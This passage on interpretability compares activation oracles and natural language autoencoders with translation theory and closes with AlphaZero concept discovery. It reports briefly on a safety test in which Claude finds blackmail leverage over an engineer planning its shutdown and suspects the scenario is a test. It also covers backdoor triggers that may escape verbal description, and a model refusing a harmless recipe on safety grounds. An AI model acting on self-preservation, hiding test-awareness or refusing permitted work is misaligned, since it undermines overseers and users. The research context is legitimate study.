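The training set had about a million examples from three sources. The first was the dataset from Pan and colleagues. The second was seven existing classification tasks, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, rewritten as yes-or-no questions. The third needed no labels because the answers came from the text itself. The oracle received activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and had to predict up to 20 of the tokens before or after them. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took only 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor (GPU).

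Success on this third task can be hard to interpret, because an oracle that has learned to recover the surrounding text can answer many questions from that text, as anyone with the prompt could. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) raised this problem and introduced a test for it, which Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt. They trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave each model a prompt containing only a name, such as "My name is Maria Silva." The oracle had to state, for example, her favourite food. The prompt doesn't mention food, so the answer has to come from what the model learned about her.

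For three models with public weights, the oracles were right about 14 per cent of the time, against about 5 per cent for untrained copies. The figure for Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35 per cent. The oracles therefore recover some information that was not in the prompt. The test itself partly explains the low scores, because the models did not know the biographies reliably. They answered more than 80 per cent of open-ended questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

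Later work suggests that much of what oracles do is still text recovery. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of their apparent successes to paraphrasing nearby text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes modest improvements from training on text the model itself produced and from choosing tasks an oracle can't solve by recovering the prompt.

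An oracle's answer counts as a match if it agrees with an answer the researchers already had. This is close to Vermeer's view that a translation's purpose decides how to judge it, since whoever asks the question decides what the rendering is about. The standard works in only one direction, since nobody could rebuild an activation from the answer "formal and professional". A different question about the same activation would produce a different rendering. Even simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by up to ten per cent in oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained themselves.

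### Descriptions that rebuild the activation

The natural language autoencoder (NLA) does not need known answers. Its verbalizer turns an activation into text, and its reconstructor turns text into an activation. Anthropic defines a good explanation as one from which the reconstructor can accurately rebuild the activation. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design, called "Consistency Lens", in 2023.

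The verbalizer is a complete copy of the model under study. Its prompt asks for a description of a "vector" and contains one special token where that vector should go. The researchers replace this token's embedding (the list of numbers the model would normally look up) with the activation, so the activation enters the network where a word would. They first scale the activation to well above the length of an ordinary embedding, possibly because a weaker signal would be lost before reaching the layers that can use it. The verbalizer then writes four or five snippets of text.

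The reconstructor is another copy of the model, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. Its only input is the description, placed inside a fixed prompt. To get the rebuilt activation, the researchers take the reconstructor's activation at the last token of the prompt, multiply it by a learned table of numbers, and add a learned list of numbers. This adjustment is needed because the reconstructor processed a description, whereas the original model processed the original text.

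Writing *h* for the original activation, *z* for the description and R(*z*) for the rebuilt activation, training tries to make the average squared error as small as possible:

*L* = E[ ‖*h* − R(*z*)‖² ].

The average covers many activations and the descriptions that the verbalizer writes for them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 before comparing, so only its direction counts. Because a raw error is hard to interpret, they report the fraction of variance explained,

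FVE = 1 − *L* / E[ ‖*h* − *h̄*‖² ],

where *h̄* is the average activation. The denominator is the error one would make by ignoring the description and always answering with the average. If that error were 0.50 and the reconstructor's error 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. It takes a description as input, and each training step adjusts its weights to bring its output a little closer to the true activation. The verbalizer can't learn this way, because its output is a sequence of separate words, and training can't move a word slightly towards a better one. It learns by trial and error instead, through reinforcement learning. For the NLAs on models with public weights, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of one activation, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each, and training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions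 like those that led to the smallest errors.

The formula for *L* doesn't require the text to be readable, or even related to the activation's content. In some early experiments, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added two things to prevent this, and both strongly influenced what NLA descriptions look like.

The first was a warm start, a round of training on examples before the trial and error began. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the examples from snippets of text cut off at random points. It was told to list the four or five features that a language model would find most important for predicting the next words, and to concentrate on what the model must be "thinking about" at the cutoff. For a passage of Korean history that stopped at "Annals of the Jos", Claude noted that the name "Joseon" had to be completed, that the text was a formal chronicle,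 and that an account of a cabinet meeting should follow. The verbalizer then practised producing these summaries from the activation at the cutoff, and the reconstructor practised producing the activation from the summaries.

Claude never saw the activations, so the verbalizer first learned to produce one language model's guess, from the text alone, about what another would attend to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The warm start alone accounts for about half of the FVE that finished NLAs reach, and to the end of training the verbalizer keeps the layout of Claude's summaries, which is short paragraphs with topic headings.

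The second addition was a penalty for drifting from this starting point. The training program compares the verbalizer's probabilities for each next word with those it had after the warm start, using the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that Andreas and colleagues used to compare beliefs. The more the probabilities differ, the more reward the verbalizer loses, so a new way of writing raises the total reward only if the gain from better reconstruction exceeds the penalty.

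Training and running an NLA both take a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, a public model from Google, the main training stage took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or about 576 GPU-hours. Once trained, an NLA writes roughly 500 tokens about each activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for much longer transcripts.

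### A match that the pair creates

Chalnev's *Cycle consistent activation oracles* independently arrived at nearly the same method. Its idea comes from translation, where translating a text from language A to language B and back should roughly recover the original. Chalnev used a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and limited descriptions to 128 tokens. The most informative difference is the warm start. Chalnev's verbalizer was first trained to answer questions and predict surrounding tokens, as activation oracles are, and its descriptions mostly guess at the text just before the activation. The NLA trained on Claude's summaries writes commentary in the style of those summaries.

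Chalnev suspects that the round trip reinforces whichever habit the verbalizer starts with. If the verbalizer begins by guessing the text, the reconstructor learns to work from guesses, and guesses then earn the highest rewards. The two systems differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this, but it fits the training, in which the verbalizer and reconstructor adapt to each other.

The standard built into an NLA is therefore directional, even though the method requires translating back. A natural match would hold for any competent translator, as the one between "Slow" and *ralentir* does. In an NLA, the reconstructor that translates back has trained on this verbalizer's descriptions. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French lowers the FVE only slightly, so the convention between the two isn't a secret code. But the same reconstructor might fail on many other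 true descriptions because it has never trained on anything like them.

Lin and Chanin tried something close to this. They gave a reconstructor ordinary SAE labels, which another model had written, and compared the rebuilt vectors with the SAE directions the labels belonged to. The scores were almost always very bad. They suspect a flaw in the set-up, and one possible reason is that a single direction is only a small part of a normal activation. The reverse worked better, and the verbalizer sometimes produced reasonable labels when they gave it SAE directions. They stress that these were informal trials.

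An NLA compares two lists of numbers, the activation and its reconstruction. Nobody compares the English with the activation during training, so a successful reconstruction doesn't by itself show that the description is true. But an NLA has an advantage over an oracle, because it describes activations without being asked a question. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions of its activations kept mentioning Russian well before the reply began. With an oracle, the researchers would have had to think of asking "Does the model think the user is Russian?", and the oracle could have said yes because the question suggested it.

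The four methods thus differ in what they compare and in how much the match depends on the translator:

| Method | What must match | Natural or directional? |
|---|---|---|
| *Translating Neuralese* | What a listener would believe after the message and after its translation | Natural where both languages draw the same distinctions, otherwise directional |
| SAE labelling | The text on which the feature is active and the text on which the label predicts activity | Natural: the pattern of activity exists before the label, and a good label leads back to it |
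| Activation oracles | The oracle's answer and an answer that researchers already know | Directional: the question decides what the rendering is about |
| NLAs | The original activation and the one rebuilt from the description | Directional: the way back depends on a reconstructor trained with the verbalizer |

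## What is lost and what is added on the way into words?

Of these methods, the natural language autoencoder (NLA) gives the most direct measure of loss, the fraction of variance explained (FVE). An FVE of 0.7 means that 30 per cent of the variation among activations is lost in converting them to words and back. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained had an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. FVE rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps increased it by a similar amount.

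Translators of novels have no measure like the fraction of variance explained (FVE). An FVE of 0.7 means that 70 per cent of the variance is explained, which is not the same as keeping 70 per cent of the meaning.

### Why a share of variance is not a share of meaning

Suppose, with invented numbers, that topic accounts for 0.70 of the variance in the bank's model's activations across messages, tone and language for 0.29, and the pretext component for 0.01. If the three vary independently, a description that conveys the topic perfectly and nothing else scores 0.70. Mentioning the pretext raises the score to 0.71. The fraud team cares most about the pretext, but in training the verbalizer could raise its score 29 times as much by describing tone and language.

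Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can similarly lose information at two points. Labels on an SAE's directions can't describe whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. More is lost when people name only some of the directions. In the GPT-2 study of sentences about Anna and Tom, Munigety found that the full SAE explained 99.7 per cent of the variance, but the fifteen directions identified with particular names explained only 31 per cent. The first figure is so high partly because the SAE was trained on 2,000 versions of a single sentence pattern, which is much easier to reconstruct than everything a model reads.

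Those fifteen directions held almost a third of the variance, yet the model rarely needed them to choose the right name. A model can also depend heavily on a small part of its internal activity for some tasks. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of activation patterns, the "J-space", each of which makes Claude more likely to say a particular word later. The J-space makes up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity and holds a few dozen concepts at a time. When the researchers removed its most active contents throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero. If the J-space's share of the variance is similar to its share of the activity, a description could omit all of it and still reach an FVE above 0.9.

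*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a LessWrong forum post, splits the reconstruction score of an NLA for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model into the parts inside and outside the J-space, to find out which one training improves. The inside part was almost complete before the trial-and-error training began, and about 95 per cent of the later improvement came from outside. This is a single run by a first-time contributor, and it needs repeating. If the result holds up, a rising FVE mostly reflects better reconstruction of things the model does not readily put into words.

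A higher FVE may also help readers little. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether someone could answer classification questions about a text from the NLA's description alone. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose only from 83 to 86 per cent between the warm start and the end of training. They suggest that the activation may lack the remaining information, that the test may be noisy, or that the information may be hard to put into words.

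### Content that stays out of the description

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, separates two of these explanations. In a "storage gap", the activation never contained the information, while in a "readout gap" it did but the verbalizer left it out. Telling them apart requires knowing the truth, so Dingeto trained small models on artificial stories and market scenes, made by filling the slots of a fixed template. In the market scenes, a probe (a simple classifier fitted to the activations) recovered the contents of certain slots 55 to 72 per cent of the time, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15 to 26 per cent of the time. The percentages may not carry over from these toy models to large ones, but the results show that a description can leave out content that a much simpler tool finds.

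Readout gaps seem to occur in large models too. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude finds material it could use to blackmail an engineer who plans to have it shut down. Claude sometimes writes that the situation looks like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had expected the NLA to reveal more than the model wrote, but they found that even its descriptions of tokens right next to such a remark did not mention the suspicion.

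Some information may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour trained into a model and set off by a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. The model may be unable to state the trigger even though other techniques can detect it in the activations, and an NLA might miss it too. The FVE would barely reflect this failure because it is averaged over ordinary text, where the trigger hardly ever appears. The researchers call this concern speculative and add that it does not seem to have hindered their own audits.

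Researchers at Anthropic replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Claude's J-space while it read a Spanish passage. When asked to name the language, Claude answered French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, Claude named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently represents the language in at least two forms, one that guides its writing and another that it uses to answer questions about the language. A rendering such as "the text is in French" would describe only the second form correctly.

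### What a language obliges its speakers to add

Translators also add details that the source leaves open. Jakobson argued that languages differ far more in what they require speakers to convey than in what they can convey. Someone translating "I hired a worker" into Russian, for example, needs to know the worker's sex. English has requirements too. A full sentence normally needs a subject and a tense, and verbs such as "suspect" or "plan" need someone who suspects or plans.

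Two renderings from versions of the blackmail test show how much grammar can contribute. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tool that reads the J-space listed single words, including "fake" and "fictional". For Claude Opus 4.6, an NLA description published by Anthropic reads "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". That sentence is in the present tense and contains a designer with a purpose, a target, and a "me" to whom the scenario feels a certain way.

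The relations that appear in the sentence but not in the word list may still be in the activation, since the two renderings come from different models and the list could not have expressed those relations anyway. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that the tool behind the list finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it cannot show who is deceiving whom. But a sentence may also add relations that the activation does not contain.

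English does allow fragments, and NLAs write many of them, such as "Consistent with swebench task format" (swebench is a coding test). Such a fragment has no tense and attributes no belief to anyone. The layout the verbalizer learns may therefore force it to add more than English grammar does. The warm-start examples always end with a feature about the final token, and, like them, the verbalizer's descriptions run to several paragraphs for every activation, whether or not there is that much to describe.

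Dingeto's template requires many specific details, much as Russian grammar requires a translator to pick a gender for the worker even when the translator cannot ask. The verbalizer confidently filled every slot, including some whose values the model could not have known because they appeared in the story only after the point where the activation was taken. Its answers for those slots were no better than chance.

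### From spelling out to making up

In 1986 the translation scholar Shoshana Blum-Kulka proposed the explicitation hypothesis, that translations tend to be more explicit than their originals even where the target language does not require it. Scholars dispute how general this tendency is. For instance, a translator might render "It was raining. She stayed at home" as "She stayed at home because it was raining." The added "because" is a reasonable reading of the original, and anyone who knows both languages can check it.

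Many additions in NLA descriptions look similar at first. An NLA described a passage about Korean historical records as mentioning the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty, which the passage did not name. This takes a sensible association too far, as if a translator had read "an old English school" and written "Eton". Other additions can't be explained this way. For a rhyme about a carrot, the NLA quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

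Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split the descriptions into separate claims and check each one against the text. Claims about themes were more often true than claims about particulars. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, Zhang and Turner (2026) give the share of true claims as 64 per cent for themes, 28 per cent for named people and things, and 24 per cent for details in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* Most of the false claims were still related to the text.

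The activation itself may explain part of this pattern. Dingeto fitted probes to activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. After a correction for lucky guesses, the probes scored about 18 per cent on the gist of a passage and 6 per cent on specific facts. If a fact is no longer in the activation, the verbalizer can't recover it, though it may still give a detail of the right kind in its place.

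*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), by Lek, Xia and colleagues, includes an example whose source text gives a singer's stage name, Jonn Hart, and real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly conveys that the passage reveals someone's real name, but it offers three wrong names, "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Two of the surnames end somewhat like Grizzell, so a trace of the name may have survived.

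Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim about the final token also appeared at the earlier positions. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. This makes sense if the text's real content persists from one token to the next while inventions vary, although a systematic mistake by the verbalizer would recur too. The check covered only claims about the text, and nobody has established that recurring claims about the model's plans or suspicions are also more reliable.

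### Nothing in the training punishes a false claim

Three studies measured how the rate of false claims changed as an NLA was trained, and none found that it fell. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it stayed roughly flat for Claude. In an NLA that Zhang and Turner trained for a small Qwen model, the share of claims that were true of the text fell from 21 per cent after the warm start to 7.6 per cent at the end. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three public models, unsupported claims became more common as the FVE rose. The studies used different models and different judges, so the flat rate for Claude may also be correct.

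Zhang and Turner also tested which additions the training removes. They first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start example, and the verbalizer learned to end its descriptions with it. The sentence disappeared within the first 12 per cent of the trial-and-error training. Descriptions in this experiment were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor.

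They then asked Claude for warm-start examples that were related to the text but false. An NLA trained from these examples reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the ordinary NLA, although only 0.7 per cent of its claims were true. This may be partly because Claude usually quoted the final word of the text correctly, even when it invented everything else. An NLA whose warm-start examples contained only the last paragraph, which describes the final token, reached 0.67. The other paragraphs evidently add little to the score, so training puts little pressure on the verbalizer to get them right.

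The comparison with explicitation fails here because translators who spell something out have usually worked out what the source implies and want their readers to follow it. A verbalizer's text goes only to the reconstructor, which doesn't need the text to be true. Dingeto found that changing a single claim to a false alternative often left the rebuilt activation the same, and in those cases reconstruction accuracy doesn't favor the true claim.

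False details may even be useful. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* replaced all the names, numbers and quotations in a set of descriptions with others of the same kind. This lowered the FVE by 0.22 on average, while rewriting the topics and leaving the names alone lowered it by only 0.07. Yet about 90 per cent of the details it replaced were already false. A wrong name can still be informative if the verbalizer tends to write it for a certain kind of activation and the reconstructor has learned that pattern.

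### Two attempts to reduce the inventions

The same post tests whether rewarding accuracy reduces the false details. A program checked whether each name and number in the description appeared in the original text, and the verbalizer received a higher reward when more of them did. Over 800 further training steps, the share that appeared rose from 12 to 42 per cent, while the FVE barely changed, from 0.413 to 0.419. At least for this model, the false details were not necessary for reconstruction.

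However, Lek and colleagues warn that this remedy, supervision from the source text, would bias descriptions away from what the activations alone contain. On the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a description that named Texas would score lower because the word "Texas" is not in the prompt. Yet people hope to learn about this kind of inference from activations.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead, without rewarding the verbalizer for agreeing with the text. The usual reconstructor makes one guess, and they show that the quality of its best guess depends only on the average of the activations that fit the description. If every activation *h* has length 1 and μ(*z*) is the average of those that could have led to description *z*, the lowest possible expected error is

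2 − 2‖μ(*z*)‖.

If an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, the description "east or west" rules out half of the possibilities. But east and west average to zero, as do all four directions together. The lowest possible error is therefore 2 with or without the description, and the verbalizer receives no reward for a true and useful statement.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description together with a blurred copy of the activation,

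*x*ₜ = *a*ₜ*h* + *b*ₜε,

where ε is random noise and *a*ₜ and *b*ₜ set how much of the activation and how much of the noise go into the mixture. The reconstructor has to remove the noise. If the blurred copy lies somewhere between north and east, the description "east or west" settles the matter. The verbalizer's reward adds up how well the reconstructor does at many levels of noise, from almost pure noise to an almost clean copy. In the four-direction example, the useful description now gains about log 2, or one bit, which is what ruling out half of the possibilities is worth. The verbalizer still has a warm start and a penalty for drifting from it.

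Lek and colleagues compared the two methods on three public models. A judge model split each description into claims and checked whether the source text supported them, counting reasonable inferences as supported. A second test measured how often a judge could answer classification questions about the text from the description alone.

| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard NLA | The same, Flow-NLA | Correct classifications, standard NLA | The same, Flow-NLA |
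|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The descriptions thus became more accurate and remained about as informative on this test. Predictions of whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification were slightly worse for Qwen and Apertus and slightly better for Gemma. Much of the benefit came from preventing a decline in accuracy. After the warm start, the share of unsupported claims rose by up to 11 percentage points under the standard method but stayed near or below its starting level under Flow-NLA.

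The new objective still rewards predicting the activation and has no separate term for truth, so false wording that helps the reconstructor can survive. Lek and colleagues also caution that some differences in how they ran the models make it hard to attribute the results to the new reward alone. Their judge skipped every claim about the model's hidden computation, because such claims can't be checked against the source text.

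## What if human language has no word for a model's concept?

NLA descriptions use ordinary words, so they may leave something out because no word for it exists. Translators often find that a language lacks the word they need, and they have several ways of dealing with this, all of which assume that readers can grasp the idea once someone explains it. That assumption is less certain when the idea comes from a model that plays chess better than any human.

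### Borrow, copy, coin or explain

The simplest remedy is to borrow the foreign word. Vinay and Darbelnet (1958), in *A Methodology for Translation*, recommend keeping "coroner" in a French story set in England, because no French magistrate has quite the same job. A translator can also make a calque, which copies the structure of the foreign expression and translates its parts. The Canadian French *parler à travers son chapeau* is a calque of "to talk through one's hat". Where a calque would be awkward, Vinay and Darbelnet suggest building a new word from Greek or Latin roots.

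The most drastic procedure on their list is adaptation, which replaces the whole situation with one that readers know. They tell of an interpreter who turned "cricket" into "Tour de France" when a speaker mentioned cricket as a very popular sport. The French delegate then thanked the speaker for referring to a typically French sport, and the interpreter had to undo the change.

Jakobson adds that people can also stretch the meaning of an old word or describe the thing in several words. When the Chukchi of north-eastern Siberia acquired a written language, a screw became a "rotating nail", chalk became "writing soap" and a watch became a "hammering heart".

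Sinaiko and Brislin (1973), in *Evaluating Language Translations*, studied twelve translators who put American aircraft manuals into Vietnamese, a language with very few technical terms at the time. The translators left some words in English and respelled others in Vietnamese letters. For "tachometer", they worked out what the instrument does and wrote the Vietnamese for "rotation measuring device". Sinaiko and Brislin call this the explain-around technique. A mechanic can understand the phrase at once, but it is less exact than the English word. A tachometer shows how fast a shaft is turning, but a "rotation measuring device" could also be a device that counts the turns.

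When no existing word fits a model's concept, interpretability researchers mostly stretch the meaning of an old word or paraphrase. The feature label "Texas", for example, may use the word in a slightly new sense. NLA descriptions paraphrase, and the training penalty for drifting from the verbalizer's original style probably discourages it from coining words. If an activation represented something without an English name, the description would most likely use the nearest familiar words, and readers couldn't tell from the description that the fit was poor.

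### A missing word or a missing concept?

The Vietnamese mechanics already understood rotation, measurement and devices, so they lacked only a word. Jakobson thought that the gap is always just a missing word, and that people can convey anything they know in any existing language. Someone from a culture without cheese can understand the word from the definition "food made of pressed curds" if they know what "curds" means. If they don't, somebody has to explain curds, and so on until the explanation uses only words they know.

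Sometimes a reader can understand an explanation only after learning something else first. A chess player can learn what a pin is from one sentence, but someone who has never seen a chessboard must first learn how the pieces move, which takes practice as well as definitions. Jakobson's claim may still be true, since people teach chess in every language, but a translator with only one sentence can't teach the reader the game.

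Hewitt and colleagues titled their position paper "We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary", but their argument is more modest. In response to the objection that we already have all the words we need, they concede that it may be possible to describe any concept in natural language, at length. They argue that such long descriptions are a burden. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one every time they mentioned it, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This argument about missing words would apply even if humans and models had all the same concepts.

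They also argue that familiar words mislead. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit, which became known as the "sentiment neuron", whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call the concept sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. They acknowledge that a name lets people refer to a concept without understanding it. To learn a concept, people also need it to be close enough to what they already know.

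### Can a whole scheme of concepts resist translation?

Some philosophers have argued that translation can fail even between experts on the same subject. In 1962, Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend both called successive scientific theories "incommensurable", a term they borrowed from mathematics, as Kuhn recalls in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*. Kuhn first applied the term to differences in method, observation and concepts. *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* (1993) describes how he later narrowed it to a local failure of translation, though McDowell (2025) argues that the claim was local from the start.

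In this later version, the trouble comes from small groups of terms that define one another and sort things into classes that only partly overlap with ours. In Ptolemy's astronomy, "planet" included the Sun and the Moon but not the Earth. After Copernicus, it included the Earth but not the Sun or the Moon. No single modern word picks out the old class. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn held that scientists could make and understand certain statements only after someone had introduced the relevant theory. For example, "The Earth is a planet" would have been close to nonsense to a follower of Ptolemy.

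Historians can still understand the older statements by setting aside their own conceptions. Kuhn therefore distinguished learning a language from translating it. A historian may learn to use Ptolemy's terms fluently and still find no modern sentence that means the same as one of Ptolemy's.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that the idea of an untranslatable scheme made no sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he remarked that Kuhn was very good at describing old science in modern terms. In Davidson's main argument, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes* summarises, a conceptual scheme is a set of languages that translate into one another, so two different schemes would have to be languages that don't. We call noises a language when we can connect them with beliefs, wishes and circumstances, and anyone who has made those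 connections has begun to translate. If nobody could translate some creatures' noises at all, we would have no reason to think that the noises were a language.

Davidson worried that this short version merely makes translatability part of the definition of language, and he added an argument about truth. We say what would make a foreign sentence true by translating it. For example, *Schnee ist weiß* is true if snow is white. Davidson held that we can't understand truth in a language apart from such translations, so we can't make sense of the alien scheme that believers imagine, one that is largely true but untranslatable.

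Davidson's argument against total failure of translation has little force for activations, because nobody needs to think of them as a language. The evidence that an activation represents something comes from how the model uses it, and a chess program would keep winning even if nobody could describe any of its activations. But part of his argument still applies. Anyone who claims that a model has a concept humans lack must offer evidence, such as the positions in which the concept is active and the moves it leads to, and that evidence already partly describes the concept in human terms.

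Davidson also rejected partial failure of translation, as *Davidson on the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (2011) notes. Interpreters have to assume that speakers are right about most things, and when disagreements remain, they can't cleanly tell whether these concern the meaning of a word or the facts. This is a good reason to doubt any sharp line between having a different concept and having a different opinion, but it doesn't show that existing words can fill every gap. Hernández Iglesias, in *Esquemas y rudimentos*, objects that denying that languages can be mutually untranslatable is incompatible with how people learn languages and how languages evolve. For example, a two-year-old's vocabulary has no translation for "mortgage", yet the child will one day learn the word.

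Davidson's argument allows for local gaps within a large shared background, and chess programs seem to fit that description. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* shows that many human chess concepts can still be predicted accurately from the program's activations.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined another network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in its deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations, but the deeper layers could hold the same human concepts in a form that the test can't detect.

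### Words that a model learns

Hewitt and colleagues propose filling such gaps with neologisms, new words that both people and models can use. They add a new word to the model's vocabulary and train only the word's embedding, using examples of what the word should mean. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't contain the word.

Most of their first experiments taught human concepts to one of Google's Gemma models. In one, Gemma had to guess a number between 1 and 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20 per cent chance of finding a randomly chosen number. A new word trained to produce varied answers raised its chances considerably.

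Another experiment tried to convey a machine concept to humans. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained a new word on the contrast between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When they later used the word to request answers with "extremely" in front of it, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average. Answers to requests for the opposite averaged 3.2, and one of them was a refusal to provide a tiramisu recipe on safety grounds. The gap is small partly because Gemma tends to give nearly everything a 4.

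In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) also asked the model, Gemma, what its new words meant. They trained seven words, each on 2,100 examples. In each example, a request for "a ~ answer" (with the new word in place of "~") was followed by an answer with some property, such as being short or flattering. No example defined the word, yet when they asked Gemma about the one trained on wrong answers, it mentioned "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

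A model can invent a definition as easily as it can invent a quotation, so the researchers replaced the new word in the prompt with the definition and checked whether the answers changed in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. If *b* is the model's normal score for the property, *t* the score of the training examples and *x* the score with the definition in the prompt, then the share of the gap that the definition closes is

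(*x* − *b*) / (*t* − *b*).

| Property | New word | Long definition | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Long definitions thus worked much better than single words, and on average almost as well as the new word. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, wrote these definitions by condensing Gemma's answers to twelve questions. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues suspect that in the "like" case, Gemini drew on how often Gemma used "like" in those answers, rather than on anything Gemma said about the word.

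Plug-in evaluation tests for equivalent effect, the standard behind Nida's dynamic equivalence, and has the same weakness. Under the definition for wrong answers, answers should contain random words, strings of characters and misspellings. Such answers score very high for wrongness, which may explain the 127 per cent, but we can't tell from the score whether the new word meant the same thing.

A word can affect a model in a way that people wouldn't expect from its meaning. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a new word on single-sentence answers, and when they asked Gemma for synonyms, its list included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the new word, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms because the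 words work on models but look odd or unrelated to people. NLA descriptions could contain similar words. For example, the reconstructor might have learned to use "lack" as a sign of brevity, while a human reader would conclude that something was missing.

These experiments show that a model can often describe what it has learned, but they don't test a concept that humans lack, because people already have words for all seven properties. An eighth word came closer to such a test. The researchers trained it on answers that a Gemini model assigned a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time when the prompt contained the new word, against 28 per cent when it contained five examples instead. Few people could recognise such an answer by looking at it, although anyone can read the concept's definition.

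### Chess concepts without names

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that the program had and humans lacked, and tried to teach them to people. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that corresponds to a direction *v* among AlphaZero's activations. To choose a move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with inferior ones and solved for the *v* that satisfies

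minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*.

Here *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the activations at step *t* of the preferred and the inferior continuation. The condition requires the concept to be at least as present in the preferred continuation as in the inferior one at every step. Minimising ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*, pushes most of the entries to zero, which keeps the concept simple.

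This produced many candidates, which Schut and colleagues filtered in two ways. First, a concept had to be teachable to another program, an earlier version of AlphaZero. Before training, this student chose the same move as the final version less than 20 per cent of the time on positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

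Second, the concept had to be new to humans. The researchers tried to rebuild each *v* from patterns in the activations that AlphaZero's own games produce, and then from patterns in the activations that grandmasters' games produce. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1 per cent.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, then took part in a three-phase study. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept. Next they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never gave them a name or description of any concept.

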